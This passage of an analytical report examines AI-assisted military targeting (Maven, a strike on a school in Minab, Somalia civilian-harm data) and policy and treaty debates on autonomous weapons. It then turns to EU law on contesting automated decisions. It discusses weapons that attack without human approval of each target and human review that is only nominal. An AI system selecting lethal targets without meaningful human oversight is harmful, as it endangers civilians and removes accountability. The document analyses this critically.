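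The reviewers may also have trusted the display too much. Officials said confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. A system that combines 150 inputs can make a target look well supported even if only one old record was used to identify the building. Several people then appear to confirm the target when they are all relying on that record.

If five reviewers each catch half of all errors and check independently, about 3% of errors get past all five. But if all five rely on the same wrong record, they all miss the error, and the last four add no protection. The lineup in Robert Dillon's case had a similar weakness, because the witness was judging the same resemblance that the software had already found.

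Reliance on a shared record seems the best explanation of the three, because it accounts for failures before and during the rush. Under this explanation, Maven isn't solely to blame, since people can rely on an old database without any AI. The short deadline and the staff cuts then removed the most likely chances for someone to check another source.

The Pentagon has the records to test whether better tools or more time would have prevented the strike. It could take the February target list, add only information available at the time, and run newer checking software on it. If the software flagged the school, the argument for better tools would be much stronger. To measure the effect of the rush, investigators could compare targets that staff had approved months earlier with those approved in the last few days. If outdated entries were equally common in both groups, lack of time was probably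 not the main problem.

Maven's logs could show whether reviewers saw when the target was classified and when the imagery was taken, how long they spent on the target, and whether anyone opened the original files. If the display hid the dates, its design was partly to blame. If reviewers could see the dates clearly and approved the target in seconds, the deadline or the way they did their jobs was more to blame.

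### Using more AI to check targets

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. Central Command, which uses Maven, does not appear to have said publicly how it applies the new tools or what happens when one flags an inconsistency.

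Checking every target this way makes sense because it takes little staff time. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 targets are misclassified. The software flags eight of these and, by mistake, 5% of the other 990. Staff then closely examine about 58 files instead of 1,000.

Two wrong targets would remain, and reviewers might trust them more because the software had not flagged them. This risk is serious because some staff already believed Maven performed such checks when it apparently didn't. The military could reduce it by telling reviewers exactly what the software compares and by planting records with known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them. The software also needs sources outside the military database, because if it only checks that two copies of an old record agree, it will miss the same mistake again.

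More software won't make up for the shortage of targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

### Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published a study of Somalia with The Intercept. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

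Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows, the figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of The Intercept's article.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
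| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five, but this change could be due to chance because the first period has only 64 strikes.

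A bigger problem with the comparison is that Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017. Before this, the military needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, and officers lower down the chain of command could approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) had earlier reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. Looser rules alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

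Maven could also have contributed, because one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, or look at a country where the rules changed but the Pentagon did not introduce Maven.

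The death counts are uncertain too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of its pre-2019 data. The military's figures are far lower. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child who died in 2018 (The Intercept, 2020).

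### What survivors can do

Survivors of a strike and the families of those killed depend largely on the military's willingness to admit what it did. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A labourer named Barakat lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

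Even when the military acknowledges a death, the family may receive little explanation or redress. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A Central Command official had said that Maven helped to identify the targets that night. The military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence, which did not explain what had happened. His brother says the family received no compensation from the United States. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that a Pentagon inquiry into the 2018 Somali case acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the troops had followed standard procedures. Such an inquiry can clear the people involved without examining whether the procedures were adequate.

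The families in Minab do not have even an official admission. In November, Iran's vice president for legal affairs said his government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court. The source is Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report that cites Iran's Press TV. Such cases face a serious obstacle because governments are generally immune from lawsuits over what their armed forces do in war.

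Outsiders can sometimes get the military to acknowledge deaths. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians it has killed. The report on 2025 acknowledged 80 deaths in a strike on a port in Yemen and 68 in a strike on a detention centre. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) recounts that Airwars had referred both cases to the military. The Iran campaign began too late for that report, but in March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it.

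Monitors, journalists and UN investigators can learn a great deal about a strike from satellite images, missile fragments and witnesses, but they can't see what reviewers saw on their screens. Sometimes the military itself may not know what part the software played. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped to select the strike that killed al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

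Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. Keeping a record of this should be feasible, because the agency that runs Project Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence. The military could keep that notice in each strike's file, along with the evidence reviewers opened and how long they spent on it. An investigator with access to the file could then tell whether anyone had checked the intelligence.

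## Rules for weapons that attack without approval of each target

The Israeli and US militaries say that people approved their targets in Gaza and Iran, though some of those approvals may have been brief or badly informed. By contrast, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The ordinary laws of war apply to such weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them, and in November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate one.

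### How the weapon chooses

Before launch, someone gives the weapon a target profile, which describes what it may attack in terms its sensors can measure. This might be a type of radar signal, or the shape and heat of a tank. After activation, the weapon searches an area, compares what its sensors detect with the profile, and attacks if the match is close enough. This doesn't require AI, since a weapon that homes in on radar signals can follow fixed rules. As the Turkish news outlet Anews explains, the person who launches the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

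People can still control the weapon through the target profile, the search area, the time limit and an abort function. These choices can matter as much as the accuracy of the software. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area, and the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. In half an hour it will make 0.05 false matches on average. If it searches for ten hours, it will average ten false matches in an area with ten times the traffic and none in an empty desert.

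An abort function helps only if the supervisor has a working radio link and enough time to use it. If she is watching 20 drones and four of them give a ten-second warning at the same moment, she has 2.5 seconds to assess each target.

### Uses in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known reported use of such weapons was in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating convoys with drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator tells it to.

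The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that drone operators in Ukraine increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers there expect that reconnaissance drones will fly without an operator, but that people will still decide on strikes.

Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because the same weapon may be able to attack with or without approval, and its wreckage won't show which mode it was in. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some American weapons can run fully autonomously, and the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of policy. A policy change could therefore make them autonomous without new hardware.

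### What American policy requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, according to an article by someone who worked on the update in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. A commander's decision to launch a weapon over a particular area for a particular time could count as appropriate judgment, even if nobody looks at the individual targets.

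According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the directive's safeguards are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be stopped, and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons. But in March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The military may not have been developing any weapon that needed the review, or it may have classified its weapons in ways that avoided it.

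A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but an operator could "select" a target by accepting a program's suggestion within seconds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the military should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would make it harder to avoid scrutiny by putting the target-finding software and the explosive in separate systems.

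In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, reported that a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a human initiates actions. Humans would then supervise actions rather than approve them, though "actions" could mean anything from turning a camera to firing a missile. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for following the laws of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the new chapter,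 because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about future systems.

On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, along with testing and compliance with the law. Its passage on accountability covers censorship, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but doesn't mention civilians the military might attack by mistake. Gallego objected that the deadline left little time to study the risks, and that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops.

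The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to be partly operational by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). No updated directive seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguards the new command's weapons will be required to have.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

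In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed about who should set these limits. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of the Maven targeting system, refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him and adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in such weapons.

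The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Trump's June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on.

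The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the country fights. Soldiers would also be in danger if a company could switch off their equipment during a battle. But switching off equipment mid-battle is different from refusing beforehand to sell a product for a task the company considers it unfit for. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit, because US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Tests could settle Amodei's claim about reliability, but neither side appears to have published any.

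### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues mainly that a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit, or where, can't properly judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians. For example, a tank fits the weapon's target profile whether it is on an empty road or beside a hospital. The commander can reduce this uncertainty by limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time, which is why the ICRC would allow some of these weapons under restrictions.

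Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people. Many campaigners consider it an affront to human dignity for a machine to kill someone because he matches a pattern. A supporter of the weapons could reply that being killed by an artillery shell is no more dignified. The practical objection is stronger, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and a sensor that looks for human shapes may not distinguish them from other soldiers.

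If a weapon unexpectedly kills civilians, a court might find that neither the commander nor the programmer committed a crime. The commander may have followed the rules, and the programmer may have had no idea where the army would use the weapon. The state would remain responsible, but victims often have no way to hold it accountable.

### The case against a treaty

States that oppose a binding treaty argue that the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution cover every weapon. A new treaty could also ban technology that later turns out to protect civilians. The argument that existing law is enough is strongest for general principles, but it leaves practical questions open, such as how long a weapon may search without anyone checking on it.

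Speed is a good reason to allow some autonomy. A ship's crew facing ten incoming missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and a defensive system is unlikely to confuse a missile over the open sea with a civilian. This argument hardly justifies sending an autonomous weapon to look for people in a town when the attacker could wait.

Jamming is a harder problem for supporters of a ban. If an enemy cuts the radio link, a drone that needs approval for each target can't attack, so an army whose drones can continue alone has a large advantage. But jamming also prevents operators from calling off an attack, so an autonomous weapon is hardest to stop in the conditions armies want it for. A time limit on its search for targets would still work without a link.

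Autonomous weapons might also be more precise. If the alternative is shelling a whole field to destroy one tank, a drone that finds the tank could spare people nearby. The right comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise use. It should include how often the army would attack in each case, because more frequent strikes could cancel out the gain in precision.

### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia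 and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report summarised in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. China and Ukraine were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how its supporters gave way. By Thursday, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the mention of negotiating and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. Under the final text,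 states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. But RBC-Ukraine reported that at an earlier meeting in September, US and Russian delegates had removed a draft's requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That rule could also have covered systems like Lavender and Maven, in which a human formally approves the attack.

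Under the new mandate, government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Her optimism is hard to share, because any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it again.

Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter and quicker, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, probably including some of the main developers of these weapons.

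### Protection without an appeal

A person whom an autonomous weapon is about to attack cannot appeal, because nobody notifies him, the target profile is probably secret, and the attack may be over in seconds. In the earlier formula for uncorrected errors, a is therefore zero, as it is for other strikes. If nobody supervises the weapon, c is also zero, and the number of wrong attacks is D × e. An army can reduce that number only by attacking less often or making fewer mistakes.

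Testing before use is especially important for weapons that attack without approval of each target. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below 1%. They can't assume the same rate in another climate, or against an enemy who disguises military trucks as ambulances. The trials also need to include civilian objects, because a weapon tested only on tanks has no chance to attack a civilian object by mistake.

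The Pentagon may not always do this work thoroughly. In October the Government Accountability Office published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on four projects said that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the principles are only guidance, so a project can ignore them without breaking a rule.

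Accountability depends on records, and many of these weapons destroy themselves when they attack. A drone would have to transmit its last images before impact, and jamming could prevent that. Before launch, the military can still record the target profile, permitted area, time limit and the name of the person who approved them. Investigators could then judge the human decisions even if they never learned what the weapon detected.

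Governments could also promise to compensate any civilian injured by one of their autonomous weapons, without requiring proof of fault. Families would still have to show whose weapon it was. After the strikes in Minab and Somalia, that kind of information came largely from journalists and outside investigators.

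## The European right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions by companies and public bodies and usually lets people contest them, for example when software refuses a loan application. But it applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation may try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on what the software decides.

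### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that change a person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it and so protects people who don't know that software decided their case.

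An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person state her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. According to the Court, any law that authorises automated decisions must secure the same rights. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A health insurer would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, to let software alone refuse claims on the basis of medical records.

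### SCHUFA and the nominal human

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

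In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether the score itself was an automated decision. If it wasn't, she couldn't get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and so wouldn't have to give one, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

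On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused loans when the score was too low.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it much harder to escape Article 22 by adding a nominal human reviewer. Suppose a bank has a clerk approve every refusal. If only the bank's final answer counted as a decision, the clerk's signature might take it outside the article. Under the ruling, the software's score was already a decision before the clerk opened the file, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the clerk was careless. If the bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants below a certain score, the score is decisive even if the clerk spends twenty minutes on each of them. A regulator can check such figures far more easily than the care a clerk took.

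The ruling leaves companies some room to avoid it. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that refuses 60% of low scorers can argue that the score isn't decisive. The case also involved one company that calculated the score and another that used it. An insurer that runs its own software and employs its own reviewers could argue that only its final answer is a decision, because it has all the information needed to explain that answer. The Court's broad definition of "decision" suggests that this argument should fail, but the ruling doesn't settle the question.

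The Court also did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute authorises the scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how lenders use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### What explanation a person can demand

The next major case was the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019.

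CK still didn't get a proper explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the federal court's decision, refused to act because it thought the agency had told her enough.

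CK sued, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

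In February 2025 the CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending her the formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. The Court said the purpose of the right is to let people state their view and contest the decision.

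The Court held that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

This is a sensible compromise, because a company has a reason to exaggerate how much must stay secret and the applicant can't check its claim. But it requires a regulator or judge who understands the system, and the Vienna court needed an expert even in a case about a €10 contract.

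### Police, insurance and military systems under the AI Act

Article 22 offers little help when a human really makes the final decision but relies on faulty software. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers software that supports human decisions. Its main duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police. These two people may still just repeat the software's mistake, as with the lineup in Robert Dillon's case.

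Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human was involved in the decision, but it doesn't give people a right to have the decision reconsidered.

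The high-risk list covers several police uses, including remote face recognition and systems that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. VioGén estimates the risk of becoming a victim. Its older version, a weighted checklist, may not count as AI, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It omits claims handling by private insurers, so a program like nH Predict might fall outside both articles if a private European insurer used it to end coverage. The list does include systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, including healthcare. Two patients who lose the same treatment could therefore have different rights depending on who pays for it.

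These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as these. The EU adopted the AI part of its reform package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

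The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a system like Lavender or Maven without complying with Article 14.

The GDPR doesn't apply to police work on crime either. A separate law, Directive 2016/680, prohibits police decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The directive's main text does not expressly give a right to contest the decision. Police can also withhold information to protect an investigation. That is often reasonable while a suspect might destroy evidence, but less so once he is in custody and needs to know that software picked him out.

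### The British reform and the proposals to change Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make such decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

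The British test focuses on what matters, because a clerk who signs without looking is not meaningfully involved. But meaningful involvement is hard to prove, since an applicant can't see how the clerk worked. Under the SCHUFA approach, a regulator can instead look at how often low scores led to refusals. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it. If they don't, a lender whose clerks read every file could fall outside the rules even though low scorers almost never get a loan. This matters less if the clerks are good at spotting the software's mistakes.

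In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that the package would weaken the requirement that automation be necessary for a contract. She worries that a company could make automation "necessary" simply by designing its service around it. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that opposes much of the package.

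For example, a bank may promise a loan decision within ten seconds. On a loose view, this makes automation necessary, because no human can review an application that fast. A stricter view is that automation isn't necessary, because the bank could lend the same money after a clerk had spent a day on the file. The looser view has some merit, since many applicants want a quick answer, and a contract exception that almost no lender can use may push lenders towards consent forms that few applicants read. The looser view would do less harm if applicants could still get a competent human to reconsider a refusal.

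The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and talks between them can't begin until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 stays in force until they agree on a final text.

Changes elsewhere in the package could affect it too. People get their explanations by requesting access to their data, and under the Council's text an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention". *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. The example is narrow, but a company might try to use the rule against someone like CK, who had good reason to keep asking.

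The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that critics of the Council's text also say it would often take user IDs and similar pseudonyms outside the GDPR, but Lewis Silkin says the text keeps the current definition of personal data. This dispute probably matters little for most decisions under Article 22, because the decision-maker knows who the person is, as when a bank refuses someone a loan.

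### Designing a process people can use

How much a right to contest helps people depends on the procedure for using it. The table compares what such a procedure needs with what the GDPR provides.

| What the person needs | What the GDPR provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Organisations must disclose that they use automated decisions | The notice often comes when they collect the data, long before the decision |
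| Reasons | An explanation on request | The person has to know to ask |
| Evidence | A copy of her own data | She may need a regulator or court to see anything the company calls secret |
| An independent reviewer | A human at the organisation, then a regulator or court | The first reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision |
| A deadline | Normally one month for the organisation to respond, or three in complex cases | Court cases can take years |
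| Suspension of the decision | Nothing automatic | The harm can continue while she waits |
| Correction of similar cases | Nothing automatic, though a regulator can order changes | Other people may never learn of the same error |

Notice comes first because people cannot use the other safeguards without it, as many of those accused of fraud in Michigan found. A refusal letter could state that software made the decision, give the main reason, list the data used and explain how to object. This would cost little, since the organisation has to write to the person anyway.

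Suspending a decision during review suits decisions that take something away. An agency that plans to stop someone's benefits or seize her tax refund can wait until a reviewer has looked at her objection. Suspension makes less sense for a refused loan, because the bank would have to pay out money it may never get back. Even where suspension makes sense, some people will object only to delay a correct decision. A short deadline for the reviewer is a better remedy for this than denying suspension to everyone.

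The last row of the table may matter most. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 5,000 people, 1% of them contest the refusal, and 80% of those succeed. Only 40 people benefit if the organisation corrects just their cases, but all 5,000 benefit if the first successful challenge obliges it to fix the rule and rerun the old cases. Abiri similarly calls for remedies that repair the rules as well as individual outcomes. A procedure can therefore achieve a great deal even if few people use it, provided that somebody investigates why each successful challenge succeeded.

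### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

Many computer scientists favour counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. The software usually searches for a small change to her data that would reverse the decision. The explanation might then read, "Had your income been €30,000, you would have been accepted." The CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a national court could accept such information as a sufficient explanation.

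This is usually only advice for next time, but if she already earns €32,000, it also shows her that the bank has the wrong figure. However, the software could equally have shown her that she would have been accepted for a smaller loan. That might also be true, but she would never learn about the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that for errors like this, it is better to show people their recorded data and ask them to check it.

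Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. An applicant who learns that the bank would have accepted her if she were a man has strong grounds to complain. But software designed to find helpful advice won't produce this explanation, because she can't act on it. Exposing discrimination might also require changing several characteristics at once. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject someone if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if both were. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test. The company also chooses which explanation to send, and may prefer one that doesn't embarrass it.

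Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of changes themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They set a limit because unlimited questions might let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. Their proposal would shift some power to the applicant, though paying case workers would remove much of the appeal of a cheap automatic explanation.

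*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* is more pessimistic about counterfactuals. Suppose a bank's software refuses an applicant but would have accepted her if she had one euro more. Two nearly identical people should normally get the same answer, so one of these decisions seems wrong. But the mistake could be accepting the slightly richer person, in which case the refusal was right. The paper proves that even if our intuitions about such cases are sound, a counterfactual shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant.

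The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is incorrect data that changed the result. The second is a relevant fact the software didn't use, such as a student's drafts of an essay it flagged as cheating. The third is different results from equally good models.

To see how this last kind works, suppose a bank trains 100 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary settings. All are equally accurate overall, but 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would accept her. Whichever answer the data support, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so if the bank chose one at random, it had at least a 40% chance of misjudging her. That is a good reason for a human to look at her file, although it doesn't prove that she should get the loan, and banks have to draw a line somewhere.

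According to the paper, the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is convincing for incorrect data, because the GDPR lets people see their data and have errors corrected. It is also plausible for new facts, since Article 22 includes the right to state one's point of view. It is much weaker for disagreement between models, because the Court required an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, and that requirement doesn't obviously extend to 99 models the company never used.

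### How often people use these rights

The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people contest automated decisions or how many succeed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a low number of disputes means that the decisions are good or that people have given up. American patients rarely appeal even when their insurer sends them a formal denial, so the second explanation is plausible.

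Enforcing the right can take years of persistence, as the two leading cases show. OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the EU court's ruling, and CK waited more than five years for hers after an Austrian court had first decided in her favour. Both then had to return to a national court. Cases that settle a new legal question are unusually slow, and later applicants can rely on the answers, but few people would spend years in court over a phone contract.

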